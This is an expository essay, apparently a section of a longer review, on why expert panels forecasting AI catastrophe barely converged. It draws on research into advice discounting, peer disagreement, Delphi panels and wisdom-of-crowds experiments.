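Still, meeting halfway can make one of the two people less accurate. It makes both more accurate only if the correct forecast is in the middle half of the gap between theirs. For forecasts of 0.1% and 25%, that means between about 6% and 19%. If the evidence supports a 2% chance, a skeptic who moved from 0.1% to 12.5% would be further from 2% than before.

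### Do people also discount evidence?

Yaniv explains egocentric discounting by suggesting that people know the reasons for their own opinions but not for their advisers'. If so, it's fairly sensible to discount an estimate that comes without reasons, and months of explaining those reasons should solve the problem.

But people also discount other people's evidence when they know exactly what it is. Conlon, Mani and colleagues (2022), in *Not Learning from Others*, asked 500 people in Chennai, India, to guess how many balls in an urn were red. Some participants drew two sets of balls themselves, while others drew one set and could ask a partner about the second. Partners split the earnings from their guesses, so they had good reason to share what they knew. After talking, people's guesses responded 54% less to their partner's draws than to their own. Their guesses responded 87% less when the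 experimenter told them what their partner had drawn, so poor communication wasn't the reason. In a second experiment, people watched their partner's draws and still responded 41% less.

The effect was smaller, at 17%, among 4,489 people online in the United Kingdom and the United States. About 77% of them said they had treated both sets of draws the same, but even this group's guesses responded 15% less to the partner's draws. The gap nearly disappeared when participants no longer had to click a button to produce their own draws. Doing something to get evidence seems to make people trust it more. If so, someone who has spent years working out her own view of AI risk will probably find it more convincing than an equally good case she hears on a call.

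People can underweight advice even when they know how reliable the adviser is. In *Adaptive yet suboptimal integration of advice in decision-making*, Zonca, Giampino and colleagues (2026) had people judge which way a cloud of dots was moving and then showed them an artificial adviser's answer. In one experiment, the researchers told participants both their own accuracy and the adviser's. Participants relied more on better advisers, but still gave their own judgments too much weight, and missed the most potential accuracy when the adviser was good.

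It's unclear how far these results apply to AI risk. Dates, balls and dots have right answers that the experimenter knows, and the advisers have nothing to gain by misleading anyone. *Behavioural responses to advice contexts* argues that some discounting is defensible because people bring habits from ordinary life, where trusting too easily can be very harmful. Yaniv's participants could also tell good advice from bad to some extent. In his third study, a computer generated advice by adding years to each person's own estimate or subtracting years from it. People gave more weight to advice that pointed towards the right date than to advice that pointed away.

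### Confirmation when feedback is far away

Karger and colleagues think the lack of movement in the 2022 tournament would be puzzling if the participants were ideal Bayesians, who revise their probabilities exactly as much as the evidence warrants, but less so if they had limited time and attention and looked for evidence that supported their existing views. This habit is embarrassing for a forecaster who gets a bad score on a question that resolves next month, but it has much milder consequences for her if the question resolves in 2100.

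Two reported findings fit this explanation. People who thought AI was especially dangerous made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the near future. They also overestimated other participants' long-range forecasts of AI risk.

The long-range forecasts are weak evidence of bias. Someone who thinks that today's AI is fairly safe but that much more capable systems will be dangerous should give ordinary forecasts for the next few years and extreme ones for 2100, however carefully she reasons. The overestimates are stronger evidence, because the organizers could check them against other people's actual forecasts, and participants had a financial reason to predict those forecasts accurately.

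Both findings are about people who were very worried about AI, so they don't show that the skeptics looked for confirmation. The skeptics might well have done so, since they were no more likely than anyone else to get feedback on their forecasts for 2100. But a skeptic would have produced the same numbers if she had looked for weaknesses in the case for concern, found them, and kept her forecast for that reason.

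Researchers who take part in adversarial collaborations show some signs of the same bias. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, five of the 29 scholars thought their opponents had changed their minds too little, and none thought the results favored the other side. All 29 came from finished or nearly finished projects, and people whose theories did badly may have been less willing to answer. One neutral arbiter had never seen anyone change their mind entirely, but thought the results hadn't warranted it.

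A tournament on geopolitical questions provides better evidence that good forecasters keep revising. In *Small Steps to Accuracy*, Pavel Atanasov and colleagues (2020) analyzed more than 400,000 forecasts on almost 500 questions over four years. The most accurate forecasters made frequent, small updates. Less accurate forecasters tended either to confirm their first forecast or to make rare, large changes.

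This counts against people who never move, but it isn't evidence that the AI risk camps should have moved a lot. The tournament's questions were about current events, and someone who never updated was probably ignoring relevant news. Accurate forecasters may also update often because they follow the news closely, and if so, updating more often wouldn't by itself make anyone else more accurate. Most of the skeptics in the AI collaboration did make small changes to their forecasts.

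### Should equally good judges split the difference?

Philosophers have debated a simpler version of this problem, in which the people who disagree are epistemic peers, meaning they have the same evidence and are equally good at judging it. David Christensen gives the example of two friends who work out their shares of a restaurant bill in their heads. One gets $43 and the other $45. If they're usually equally reliable, neither has much reason to think the other made the mistake, and both should become less confident.

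Adam Elga defends a general rule of this kind, the equal weight view. Before comparing answers, each friend would have said that if they disagreed, the other was as likely to be right as she was. Learning that they disagree shouldn't change her estimate. It would be odd to conclude that her friend is worse at arithmetic merely because they got different answers.

Thomas Kelly objects that splitting the difference neglects the original evidence. Suppose the evidence supports a forecast of 5%. One person reads it correctly and says 5%, while her peer misreads it and says 45%. If they split the difference, both end up at 25%. Kelly thinks the disagreement gives both a reason to reconsider, but the evidence still supports the forecast of the person who read it correctly, so she should move less.

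Kelly's view is hard to use as advice because the person who misread the evidence also thinks she read it correctly. At most one of the AI risk camps can use Kelly's view to defend itself, unless the same evidence can reasonably support estimates of both 0.1% and 25%. Some philosophers think that evidence can support more than one conclusion, especially for people who start from different assumptions.

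The equal weight view would have required both camps to move much more than they did. Two people who start at 0.1% and 25% would meet at 12.5% if they averaged their probabilities, or at 1.8% if they averaged on the log-odds scale. The skeptics finished far below both figures, and the concerned camp finished far above them.

But the camps may not have regarded each other as peers. Elga himself thinks people in complicated disputes often disagree about so many related questions that they have no reason to consider their opponents equally reliable. Rosenberg and colleagues found, for example, that the concerned camp was more willing to rely on theoretical arguments with several steps, while the skeptics tended to doubt that such arguments help much in forecasting. A skeptic who is right about this has good reason to think the concerned camp's forecasts are less reliable than hers.

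Christensen argues that people should assess their opponents' reliability without relying on the reasoning in dispute. Otherwise, anyone could dismiss any opponent for being wrong about the question under discussion. Without that reasoning, the two camps can only compare credentials, and these don't seem different enough to justify giving the other side's view a weight near zero.

Both camps treated some people's opinions as evidence. One of the most informative cruxes for each camp was whether their peers would change their minds about AI risk. Rosenberg and colleagues suspect this is mainly because participants would see a change of mind by someone whose reasoning they trust as a sign that important new information had appeared. The same logic applies to an opponent's existing opinion, if she's at all trustworthy.

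### When a forecast already includes the other side's opinion

In the advice experiments, participants made their first estimates before learning anything about their advisers' answers. The AI risk panelists knew more about each other's views before their debate. The skeptics in the 2023 collaboration had already taken part in the 2022 tournament, so they knew that many researchers put the risk far above 1%.

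A skeptic's private forecast may therefore already include some deference to her opponents. Suppose her own reading of the arguments suggests a 0.01% chance of catastrophe, but she gives a 1% weight to researchers who say 10%. Her forecast is

0.99 × 0.01% + 0.01 × 10% = 0.11%

If she then meets one of those researchers and he says 10%, she learns nothing about his opinion that she hadn't already included. Moving towards him again would count the same opinion twice, as people in DeGroot's model do. An observer who calculated her weight of advice would get zero, although about 90% of her forecast comes from deferring to people she disagrees with.

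This is a good reply to the claim that she should move when she hears his number, but a weaker one to the claim that she should move when she hears his arguments, because she may not have heard them before, or may have heard a worse version. It also fits some participants better than others. In Karger and colleagues' study, the participants most concerned about AI risk overestimated other people's forecasts, so they can't have fully accounted for how much others disagreed with them. Learning the actual forecasts gave them a reason to lower their own.

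The typical skeptic worked on the collaboration more than twice as long as the typical concerned participant, but the skeptics' median forecast moved less. This is some evidence against the explanation that the camps simply needed more time with each other's arguments. It doesn't rule it out, because the skeptics had already spent months on the tournament and the camps differed in many other ways.

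*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) does link familiarity with small changes in opinion. At the event, held at Harvard in March 2026, Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued for 13 minutes that sufficiently advanced AI could cause human extinction. Greg Kestin then questioned him for about 35 minutes and raised counterarguments. Before and after the event, 89 audience members chose one of seven ranges for the probability that AI would cause extinction or something similarly bad, assuming that AI companies continue largely unimpeded.

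| Earlier familiarity with the arguments | People | Raised | Unchanged | Lowered | Mean change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 40% | 0% | +12 points |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 52% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 75% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert | 10 | 0% | 80% | 20% | −4 points |

The experts didn't start out with higher estimates than the newcomers, and people's familiarity had no significant correlation with their estimates before the talk. This complicates the natural reading that the experts hardly moved because they had already heard the arguments. If the arguments deserve a 12-point increase and the experts had already made it, they should have started out higher. Perhaps they also knew counterarguments that cancelled the increase, or the newcomers were too easily persuaded. The experts could also just have been stubborn.

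The study is small and has some obvious problems. Only ten people called themselves experts, and they rated their own familiarity after the talk. Soares gave the talk and co-wrote the study. The ranges were up to 20 points wide, so someone who went from 42% to 58% would count as unchanged. The audience also heard from a single advocate, while the AI risk panels brought together people with opposing views.

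### Why a forecaster can't predict which way she'll move

Even a panelist who expects to learn a lot from a debate shouldn't expect it to raise or lower her forecast on average. If she expects a shift in either direction, she should change her forecast now.

To see why, suppose she's about to learn whether some crux is true. Call the chance that it's true c, her later forecast if it is p₁, and her later forecast if it isn't p₂. The catastrophe can happen with the crux being true or with it being false, so her forecast today has to be

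p = c × p₁ + (1 − c) × p₂

A forecaster's current forecast should equal the average of the forecasts she might hold later, weighted by how likely she thinks each one is. Rosenberg and colleagues give the example of a concerned participant who puts the chance of catastrophe at 25%. She thinks a certain crux has a 20% chance of being true. If it is, she'll drop to 6.2%, and if it isn't, she'll rise to 29.7%. The weighted average, 0.2 × 6.2% + 0.8 × 29.7%, is 25%.

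She can still expect to move 7.5 points on average, but the possible rises and falls balance. A skeptic at 1% might face a crux that again has a 20% chance of being true, and that would take her to 3.37% if true and 0.41% if false. On average, the skeptic can expect to move just under one point. Small absolute changes are therefore normal for people who start near zero, even if they take the evidence seriously.

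Steady group medians are compatible with good reasoning, because if skeptics could foresee that talking to the concerned camp would raise their forecasts on average, they should have raised them before the conversation. Likewise, the newcomers at Harvard could easily have guessed which way Soares would argue. If they could also have guessed that his talk would persuade them, they should have either started with higher estimates or discounted some of what he said.

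The rule is about the average change, so rises and falls needn't be equally likely. The skeptic in the example has an 80% chance of moving down slightly and a 20% chance of moving up by more. A whole group can also move the same way if its members see the same news. Shared news partly explains why every concerned participant who changed a forecast lowered it, which would otherwise be suspicious.

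Obeying the rule doesn't make a forecast good, either. Someone who decides never to change her mind obeys it perfectly, because her later forecast always equals her present one. People can also be consistent and still expect too little from evidence. One of the best cruxes in the collaboration was whether evaluators would find by 2030 that AI had dangerous abilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. By the participants' own estimates, learning the answer would, on average, narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents only from 22.7 points to about 21.5. Anyone who expects so little from seven years of AI progress has little reason to expect much from eight weeks of conversation, but the low expectation could itself be the mistake.

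It's harder to excuse individuals who don't move at all. Any relevant information in a conversation should change a forecast, unless different pieces of information happen to cancel out. Five of the eleven concerned participants finished with the same forecast they started with, as did two of the eleven skeptics, counting the one who only corrected a typing error. Some of the five may have been rounding, since a person whose estimate falls from 25% to 24% may not bother to report it. But forecasts of around 25% leave plenty of room to move in both directions, so if anyone failed to listen, the unmoved members of the concerned camp are at least as likely as the skeptics to have done so.

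## Do Delphi panels converge because of better arguments or because of conformity?

Conformity explains more of the convergence than arguments do. Delphi panelists move towards the group's answer even when nobody has given them a reason to, or when the organizers have made the answer up. But panelists who were badly wrong are more likely to move, so the panel's combined answer usually becomes slightly more accurate.

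This matters for AI risk because the panelists of 2022 and 2023 barely converged. If other expert panels converge by working out who's right, the AI panelists failed at something that others manage. Their lack of convergence is less concerning if people on other panels mostly just drift towards the middle.

### How a Delphi study works

Norman Dalkey and Olaf Helmer developed Delphi at the RAND Corporation in the early 1950s to gather experts' judgment, without a meeting, on questions with too little data for calculation. Dalkey (1969), in *The Delphi Method*, describes three problems with meetings. The people who talk most tend to have the most influence, although how much they talk has little to do with how much they know. People spend much of the time on their own interests or the group's instead of the question. They also give way to the majority, as Solomon Asch had shown in experiments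 where people went along with a group that was plainly wrong.

Delphi addresses each of these problems. Panelists answer questionnaires anonymously, so a forceful person has no special influence over the others. They communicate only through summaries that the organizer prepares between rounds, which keeps out irrelevant talk. The group's answer is a statistic, usually the median of the final answers, so panelists don't have to agree and everyone's opinion counts.

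OBrien (1978), in *The Delphi Technique and Educational Planning*, sets out the usual steps:

1. The organizer chooses a panel, and everyone answers the questions alone.
2. The organizer works out the median and the quartiles, which mark off the middle half of the answers, and sends these to the panel.
3. Panelists reconsider. Anyone whose answer is unusual has to explain it in writing.
4. The organizer sends round the new figures together with the explanations, and the panelists answer again. This continues until the answers stop changing much.

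Delphi organizers give panelists very different kinds of feedback. *The power of social influence on estimation accuracy* (2014) explains that it can be a set of individual estimates, summary statistics or a set of arguments. A panel can therefore complete a Delphi study without anyone hearing an argument, in which case arguments can't explain any convergence.

### What Dalkey's experiments showed

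Dalkey (1968) reported in *Experiments in Group Prediction* that a panel's answers usually moved closer together in every round, but mainly between the first and the second. Where he could check the answers, they also became more accurate.

He and his colleagues then ran a larger series of experiments in 1968, mostly with students from the University of California, Los Angeles. The students answered questions taken from almanacs, such as how many telephones were in use in Africa in 1965. They didn't know the answers but knew enough to guess. Groups of 11 to 30 people answered, saw the group's median and quartiles, and answered again. In some experiments, people answered a second time without any feedback, to test whether thinking again was enough by itself. The table shows how many questions the group's median became more accurate on, and how many it became less accurate on.

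| What happened between the two answers | More accurate | Same | Less accurate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feedback of median and quartiles, all groups | 89 | 80 | 51 |
| A day's wait, with feedback | 8 | 7 | 5 |
| A day's wait, no feedback | 9 | 2 | 9 |
| Half an hour's wait, no feedback | 4 | 9 | 7 |

When feedback changed the median, the new median was better 64% of the time. That is too often to be luck, but Dalkey admits that the improvement was small and much less dramatic than the convergence. Groups that reconsidered their answers without feedback didn't improve. He adds that these groups did improve once they got feedback, but his figures support this for only one of the two. That group's third answers were better than its second on nine questions and worse on five, while the other group's were better on six and worse on six.

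Feedback can make people converge completely without improving the median. Suppose five panelists answer 10, 20, 40, 80 and 90. The median is 40, and it stays at 40 however far the other four move towards it. It changes only if someone crosses to the other side. So the 89 improvements can't come only from people moving towards the number they were shown.

Dalkey found that the chance that someone would change an answer rose almost linearly with the answer's distance from the median, until the answer was about twice as far from the median as the quartile on that side. The size of the change also depended on this distance. But among people equally far from the median, those further from the true answer moved more. Dalkey compares this to two forces, a strong pull from the median and a weak pull from the truth.

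The weak pull makes Delphi more than copying. Nobody had told these students the right answers, and in most of the experiments nobody had given them reasons either. The ones who were badly wrong must have sensed that their answers were shaky, and seeing the median prompted them to revise.

Dalkey also thought his groups had converged too much. In the first round, the median's average error was roughly proportional to the spread of the answers, so disagreement was a rough guide to how wrong the group might be. After feedback, the same spread corresponded to a larger error, so anyone who judged the second-round answers by how closely people agreed would have trusted them too much.

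### What happens when the feedback is false

Researchers can separate the influence of the group's median from that of the truth by reporting a false median. O'Brien's review cites three studies that gave panelists false results from the first round. In each, the mean answer in the second round moved towards the false results. In a well-known Delphi study on goals for a school of education, Frederick Cyphert and Walter Gant told panelists that the group had rated a goal highly when it had actually rated it below average. In the next round, panelists rated that goal well above average.

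Scheibe, Skutsch and Schofer (1975), in *Experiments in Delphi Methodology*, followed one such falsehood over several rounds. They had 21 people rate nine goals for a planned transport route on a nine-point scale. After the first round, they altered the results for the goal of keeping building and running costs low, so that its mean looked markedly different. They picked this goal because people had largely agreed about it and the false figures would surprise them. Participants saw no reasons for the figures, but a number of people still moved towards the false mean in the second round.

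By the third round, the ratings had mostly returned to where they started, though they stayed slightly lower for the rest of the study. Scheibe and colleagues suggest that when people saw the true second-round ratings, they thought the group was moving toward their original view and felt free to return to it. If so, they were following the group both when they left their original view and when they returned to it.

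These results show conformity, because people changed their answers when only other people's answers had changed. They don't necessarily show herding, because moving towards a false median is reasonable for someone who trusts the organizer and believes the median is real. The median of twenty sensible people is good evidence. If everyone's errors were independent and equally large, her best estimate would give her own answer the same weight as each of the others, or about 5%.

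That defense works better for facts than for priorities. How much other people care about building costs is fairly weak evidence about how much she should. It also works better for the second round than for later ones, when the group's answer mostly repeats what she has already taken into account. In *Investigating expert bias toward statistical group feedback in the Delphi Technique*, Tolon (2005) asked people with a background in mathematics to estimate the areas of irregular shapes, which they were well qualified to do, and gave them false figures for the group's answer. Most tended to move towards those figures, further rounds strengthened the effect, and participants' confidence mostly rose.

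In a critique that RAND itself published in the 1970s, Harold Sackman called the agreement that Delphi produces "specious consensus" and thought its users mistook a collection of raw opinions for systematic prediction. Helmer replied that the attack was vituperative and rested almost entirely on misconceptions, and a journal devoted a whole issue to responses to the critique.

Sackman was right that agreement at the end of a Delphi study is poor evidence of accuracy, since an organizer can produce some of that agreement with invented numbers. OBrien also cites research by Barnette and colleagues, who found that rounds after the first added little useful information beyond a smaller spread of answers, and that people converged less when more time passed between rounds. But this doesn't mean that Delphi makes answers worse, since a real median, unlike an invented one, usually contains a good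 deal of information.

Anonymity removes only some of the pressure to conform. Bolger and Wright, in *Improving the Delphi process*, point out that panelists can still feel pushed towards a consensus they can see, and that they may take another panelist's confidence as a sign of status even when it is weak evidence of expertise. In Scheibe and colleagues' study, the people who had moved closest to the majority were less satisfied with the process. The researchers worried that anonymity might even make it easier to conform, because people can change their answers on paper while keeping their original opinions.

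### Is Delphi more accurate than averaging or meeting?

Gene Rowe and George Wright reviewed the Delphi experiments in 1999 and 2001. Delphi groups were more accurate than a simple average of separate estimates in twelve studies, less accurate in two and about equal in two. They were more accurate than ordinary meetings in five comparisons, less accurate in one and about equal in two.

This is the best evidence that something useful happens between rounds. In most of these studies, stopping after the private forecasts and averaging them would have given a less accurate answer. But counting the studies in which Delphi did better doesn't show how much better it did. The editors' *Introduction to Paper and Commentaries on the Delphi Technique*, which accompanied the 1999 review, warns that there are few validation studies and that these often don't describe the relevant conditions.

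O'Brien's earlier survey of studies comparing Delphi with meetings is less favorable to Delphi. One researcher found Delphi more accurate than a committee, while another found that meetings did slightly better, though the difference was not statistically significant. Delphi produced the worst solutions of three methods compared on a problem that needed technical accuracy. Several researchers had also changed one of the methods so much that the comparison was hardly fair. For example, one had the Delphi panelists exchange their written answers while sitting in the same room.

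Dalkey's own comparisons favour Delphi, but not conclusively. Two groups of five graduate students each answered half of their twenty questions by questionnaire and half by discussion. The questionnaires gave the more accurate answer 13 times and the discussions 7 times, a difference that could easily be due to chance. When the economist Robert Campbell had students forecast 16 economic indices, Delphi did better on 13 and the students' usual methods on 2. He then had the Delphi groups meet to agree on some of the forecasts, and most of those became less accurate.

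### Do reasons help more than numbers?

If panelists converge because of better arguments, sharing arguments should make their answers more accurate. Dalkey tested this with two groups. In one, panelists whose second answers fell outside the middle half of the first-round answers had to write down their reasons, and the whole group saw a summary before the third round. The other group saw only numbers. The reasons didn't make the answers more accurate. In an earlier experiment where panelists also saw reasons, the answers were most accurate in the second round and then got worse, but without a comparison group Dalkey couldn't tell whether the reasons caused the decline.

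Students guessing the number of telephones in Africa may not have had useful reasons to share. In *The Delphi Method, IV*, Dalkey, Brown and Cochran (1970) gave people a relevant fact along with the median and quartiles of the group's answers. People then changed more of their answers, and accuracy improved by a statistically significant amount. The same researchers also tried to reduce the median's influence by telling each person only where her own answer ranked in the group, but this worked no better than the usual feedback.

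In 1996, Rowe and Wright found more encouraging evidence for sharing reasons. Between rounds, they gave some forecasters no feedback, some the group's statistics, and some the other panelists' reasons. The forecasters who saw reasons changed their forecasts the least, but only their changes tended to improve accuracy.

This experiment is a problem for anyone who measures a panel's success by how far its members move, because the forecasters with the best feedback changed their forecasts the least. Unlike a median alone, reasons give people a way to judge whether someone else's number deserves any weight, and they often decide that it doesn't.

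Bad reasons can also persuade people. Bolger, Rowe and colleagues (2023), in *Virtuous opinion change in structured groups*, mention an earlier finding that people accept advice much more readily when it comes with reasons, and that written reasons work better than spoken ones. This explains why arguments might make panels converge, but accuracy depends on whether the more persuasive arguments are usually the correct ones.

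### When holding still helps the panel

Delphi can improve a panel's answer without any exchange of arguments if the better-informed panelists keep their answers and the others move theirs closer. Dalkey divided his panelists into holdouts, who kept their first answer, and swingers, who changed it. The holdouts' first answers tended to be more accurate than the swingers'.

For example, suppose that six holdouts have a mean forecast of 10% and four swingers have a mean of 30%, so the panel's mean is 18%. If the holdouts stay where they are and the swingers move halfway to the panel's mean, the swingers' mean falls to 24% and the panel's to 15.6%. If the evidence supports 10%, the panel's error has fallen from 8 percentage points to 5.6. The swingers can bring about this improvement by moving towards the group, without knowing who is well informed.

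The same arithmetic makes the panel less accurate if the holdouts are wrong. If the evidence supports 25%, the error rises from 7 points to 9.4. The panel's mean moves towards the people who don't change their estimates, which is also why stubborn people gain influence in DeGroot's model of repeated averaging.

Dalkey's data support this account but show that it's incomplete. The whole group's mean was more accurate than the holdouts' mean in 94 cases in the first round and 125 in the second. This couldn't have happened if the swingers had only moved towards the group's mean, because the group would then have remained less accurate than the holdouts wherever it started out less accurate. Some swingers must have moved further in the right direction than the feedback alone would have taken them. Dalkey thought they were using knowledge that hadn't gone into their first answers, but he couldn't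 explain how the feedback brought it out.

Holdouts help only if knowledgeable people are more confident than others and confident people are harder to move. The evidence linking knowledge to confidence is weak. Across Dalkey's groups, the correlation between accuracy and self-rated confidence or competence ranged from 0.07 to 0.65. When he picked out the people who rated themselves highly, they never did better than the whole group. The ratings were useful only as averages, since a group's answer tended to be more accurate on questions where its members felt surer.

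It is also uncertain whether confident people are less likely to change their minds. In a 2011 study by Fergus Bolger and colleagues, panelists forecast Australian rules football, and the less confident ones were more likely to change their forecasts. But Bolger and colleagues found no such relationship in their 2023 experiment. In the 2011 study, they also compared the forecasts with sports pundits' expectations rather than match results, so the study is better evidence of who changes their forecasts than of whether the changes improve accuracy.

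Well-informed people don't always stick to their estimates, either. In *Improving deliberation*, Collins discusses an experiment by Janet Sniezek in which groups picked their best member to decide for them. The chosen members moved towards the group's mean and became less accurate.

It may also be hard to identify the well-informed people. O'Brien reviewed studies that compared experts' answers with those of students, housewives and other laypeople, often in Delphi studies, and most found little difference. In some early research on predicting social and political events, people who knew more did only slightly better. Many of these comparisons tested whether the two groups gave similar answers rather than whether the answers were right, so they don't show that expertise is useless. But they suggest that a panel can't assume its most knowledgeable members will be its most accurate.

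### Virtuous opinion change

Bolger and colleagues use the term "virtuous opinion change" for a revision that brings a forecast closer to the truth, an idea they took from Dalkey's "pull of the truth". It is a better measure than convergence because panelists can join a mistaken majority, and a panelist who moves away from the rest may be getting closer to the truth.

In their experiment, 30 people first answered ten yes/no questions about upcoming events and gave reasons. Another 252 people then answered the same questions. After each answer, they saw between 6 and 18 of the earlier answers with their reasons, and could change their own. This simulated panels of 7, 10, 13, 16 or 19 people. Some participants saw one argument for each side, repeated in different versions, and others saw three different arguments for each side.

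Two-thirds of the answers each participant saw were the opposite of her own, whether she had said yes or no. The majority was therefore no guide to the truth, since it opposed people who were right as well as people who were wrong.

Even in the panel sizes where people changed their answers most often, they changed only slightly more than one in ten. Changes became rarer as panels grew from 7 to 10 people, then more common again up to 19. Bolger and colleagues suspect, but haven't tested, that people weighed the arguments in small panels, had too much to read in middle-sized ones, and simply followed the majority in large ones.

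Virtuous change was measured as each person's number of switches from wrong to right minus their number of switches from right to wrong. Neither the size of the panel nor the variety of arguments affected this score. Overall, about as many changes made answers worse as made them better. On one question, changes for the worse clearly outnumbered changes for the better, so the misleading arguments were probably the more persuasive ones.

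Argument did slightly better than the equal number of good and bad changes suggests, because more people started out right than wrong. Suppose 70 out of 100 people are right at first, and five switch in each direction. Then 17% of those who were wrong have changed their minds, compared with 7% of those who were right, so the people who were wrong were more willing to move. The experiment seems to have found a weak pull of the truth, as Dalkey did, and it would probably have produced a net improvement if the majority shown to people had been real.

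The setup made large changes unlikely. Panelists could only answer yes or no, so they couldn't move partway between the two, although they could change their stated confidence. They were also reading answers strangers had written earlier, and Bolger and colleagues note that people in real Delphi studies usually change their opinions a good deal more. Panelists who scored higher on a test of open-minded thinking changed their answers more often, which fits the idea that many of the others read the arguments with a bias towards their own side.

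### How much of this carries over to AI risk?

Dalkey's students answered almanac questions, which have known answers, from whatever they happened to remember. He found that they did best with about thirty seconds per question, and warned against applying this finding to harder kinds of estimate. A median alone is a lot of information for someone who has just guessed at a number, but very little for the skeptics in the 2023 collaboration, who already knew how widely others disagreed with them.

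Dalkey thought, based on some less formal experiments, that short-run forecasts behaved much like almanac questions. Brockhoff saw that many conclusions about Delphi would not hold if the two kinds of question differed, so he tested this in *The Performance of Forecasting Groups* (1975). He had bank employees answer questions about financial facts from the previous months and forecast similar figures for the coming ones. According to Bolger and colleagues, which panel sizes did best depended on the type of question. Brockhoff ran only one Delphi panel of each size, so this could be chance, but it gives little reason to extend results from almanac questions to long-range forecasts, such as those for the year 2100.

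The account of informed holdouts applies especially poorly to the AI collaboration. Dalkey's holdouts tended to be near the median, which was usually a decent guide to the truth, so keeping an answer was a fair sign of accuracy. In the AI collaboration, almost everyone was far from the median, and people who kept their forecasts could be at either end. The skeptics moved less than the concerned camp, but this doesn't show that they knew more.

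Delphi has worked poorly before when panelists held firm opinions. OBrien describes a study in which prison counselors and psychologists had to recommend sentences. The researchers concluded that Delphi doesn't suit questions on which panelists' opinions are fixed, and that a modified meeting would work better. Dalkey likewise mentions evidence that people converge very little when asked about their personal values. Forecasts of AI catastrophe aren't values, but they depend on general views about technology and institutions, which people don't readily give up because the panel's median differs from their own.

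Long-run forecasts also suffer from errors that the whole panel shares, which rounds of feedback can't remove. For *Should we trust the oracle?* (1977), researchers asked participants in a 1969 Delphi forecast to review their predictions. The forecasts had been too optimistic, and many of the participants had become thoroughly disillusioned with the project.

People still use Delphi for questions of this kind, as in Noetel's study of AI risks. If the experts in such a study agree more in the last round than in the first, the experiments give little reason to attribute this to the arguments they exchanged, unless their written reasons show what changed their minds. Khan and Prithula (2025) replaced the experts with language models, which rate and revise anonymously over several rounds. They designed the method for problems with no correct answer to check against, so it is impossible to tell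 whether the simulated experts are moving towards the truth or only towards one another.

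## Does seeing other people's estimates make a crowd less accurate?

Seeing other people's estimates sometimes makes a crowd less accurate, although it usually makes the individuals in it more accurate. Researchers have argued about this since 2011, partly because some measure the accuracy of individuals and others measure the accuracy of their combined estimate. Suppose a man guesses far too high, sees that everyone else guessed lower, and lowers his estimate. His own estimate has improved, but the crowd's average may be no better than before, and it may be worse if other people moved the wrong way.

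Outside Delphi studies, researchers have let people see every estimate, chat online, argue face to face, or answer one after another, and the results differ a lot.

### The Zurich experiment

The usual evidence that seeing other people's estimates makes a crowd less accurate comes from Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues (2011), in *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect*. They asked 144 students in Zurich six questions about Swiss geography and crime, such as how many murders the authorities registered in 2006. Each session had twelve students, who sat in separate cubicles and answered every question five times. Between answers, they saw the group's mean for two of the questions, everyone's estimates for another two, and nothing for the last two. They earned money only for being close to the truth, so agreeing with the group earned them nothing in itself.

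Students who saw other people's estimates converged strongly, but the crowd's error barely changed. They also became more confident than students who saw nothing.

Many of the students' guesses were wrong by a factor of about ten, and a few enormous guesses can make an ordinary mean far too high. The mean of their first guesses for the number of murders was 838, although most guesses were far lower and the true number was 198. Lorenz and colleagues instead measured the crowd's accuracy by the geometric mean, which averages the logarithms of the guesses, so that one guess ten times too high cancels one ten times too low. The geometric mean for the murders was 174.

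The crowd's error fell slightly, especially when students saw the group's mean, but this was mostly luck. The students' typical guesses were too low and the ordinary mean was too high, so students who moved towards the mean also tended to move towards the truth. On questions that people usually overestimate, the same feedback might have made the crowd less accurate.

The evidence that social influence "undermined" the crowd is therefore mostly about the spread of the estimates. The truth ended up nearer the edge of the group's range. Ideally, six of the twelve estimates would be above the truth and six below. The researchers counted the estimates on whichever side had fewer, and social influence lowered that count by about one. This happens almost automatically when estimates bunch together around a slightly wrong point, but it could badly mislead someone who assumes that the truth is somewhere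 in the middle of the experts' answers.

Farrell (2011), in *Social influence benefits the wisdom of individuals in the crowd*, replied that the individual students' estimates had become more accurate, which would have earned them more money. Rauhut (2011), in *Reply to Farrell*, accepted this. If the crowd's error stays the same and the spread of estimates shrinks, the average individual error has to fall. But he thought the group had developed "collective tunnel vision".

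Farrell also connected the students' greater confidence with their greater accuracy, but Rauhut objected that the students learned their earnings only after stating their confidence. This isn't a strong objection, because a student who has just moved towards the average of twelve people has a good reason to feel surer without knowing her earnings. Rauhut's worry about outsiders is more serious. A government that consults twelve confident experts who nearly agree may not realize that they agree because they saw one another's answers.

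### The same result with a better reputation

People often cite *The power of social influence on estimation accuracy* as evidence for the opposite conclusion. In that paper, Burcu Gürçay, Barbara Mellers and Jonathan Baron asked undergraduates 16 questions, with 92 to 96 students in each of three conditions. In one condition, students answered twice on their own. In the other two, they answered, chatted online for 90 seconds in groups of eight to ten, and answered again.

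Students who chatted improved on 75% of the questions, while those who worked alone didn't improve on any. When asked for the height of the world's tallest building, for example, the median student in one chat condition was off by 1,723 feet before the discussion and 1,148 feet after it. Unlike in Zurich, confidence didn't rise consistently.

But these improvements are in individual students' answers, so they support Farrell's point without showing whether the crowd's average improved. In *Network Structures of Collective Intelligence*, Becker, Almaatouq and Horvát (2020) reanalyzed the same data and found that the group's mean had become more accurate in 55% of cases, which is not significantly better than chance.

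Gürçay and her colleagues also reanalyzed the Zurich data with their own measure of accuracy and found that social influence had helped. When they applied the Zurich team's measure to their own data, they reached much the same conclusions as that team. So the two experiments hardly conflict. In both, individuals became much more accurate, while their combined estimate improved little.

### Who influences the crowd

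Becker, Brackbill and Centola (2017) found clearer improvements in the average itself. People answered estimation questions online, then revised their answers twice after seeing other people's. A control group revised without seeing any. In some networks, everyone had the same number of contacts. In others, everyone saw the answers of one randomly chosen central person.

In the networks where everyone had the same number of contacts, the crowd's mean moved towards the truth. The more accurate people revised their estimates less, like the holdouts in Dalkey's Delphi experiments, and so had more influence.

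In the centralized networks, the mean moved towards the central person's estimate. It usually didn't move far, so the crowd improved if her estimate was on the same side of the mean as the truth and got worse if it wasn't. For example, suppose the mean is 40 and the truth is 30. A central person who says 20 will pull the mean towards the truth, even though her estimate is as far off as the crowd's was.

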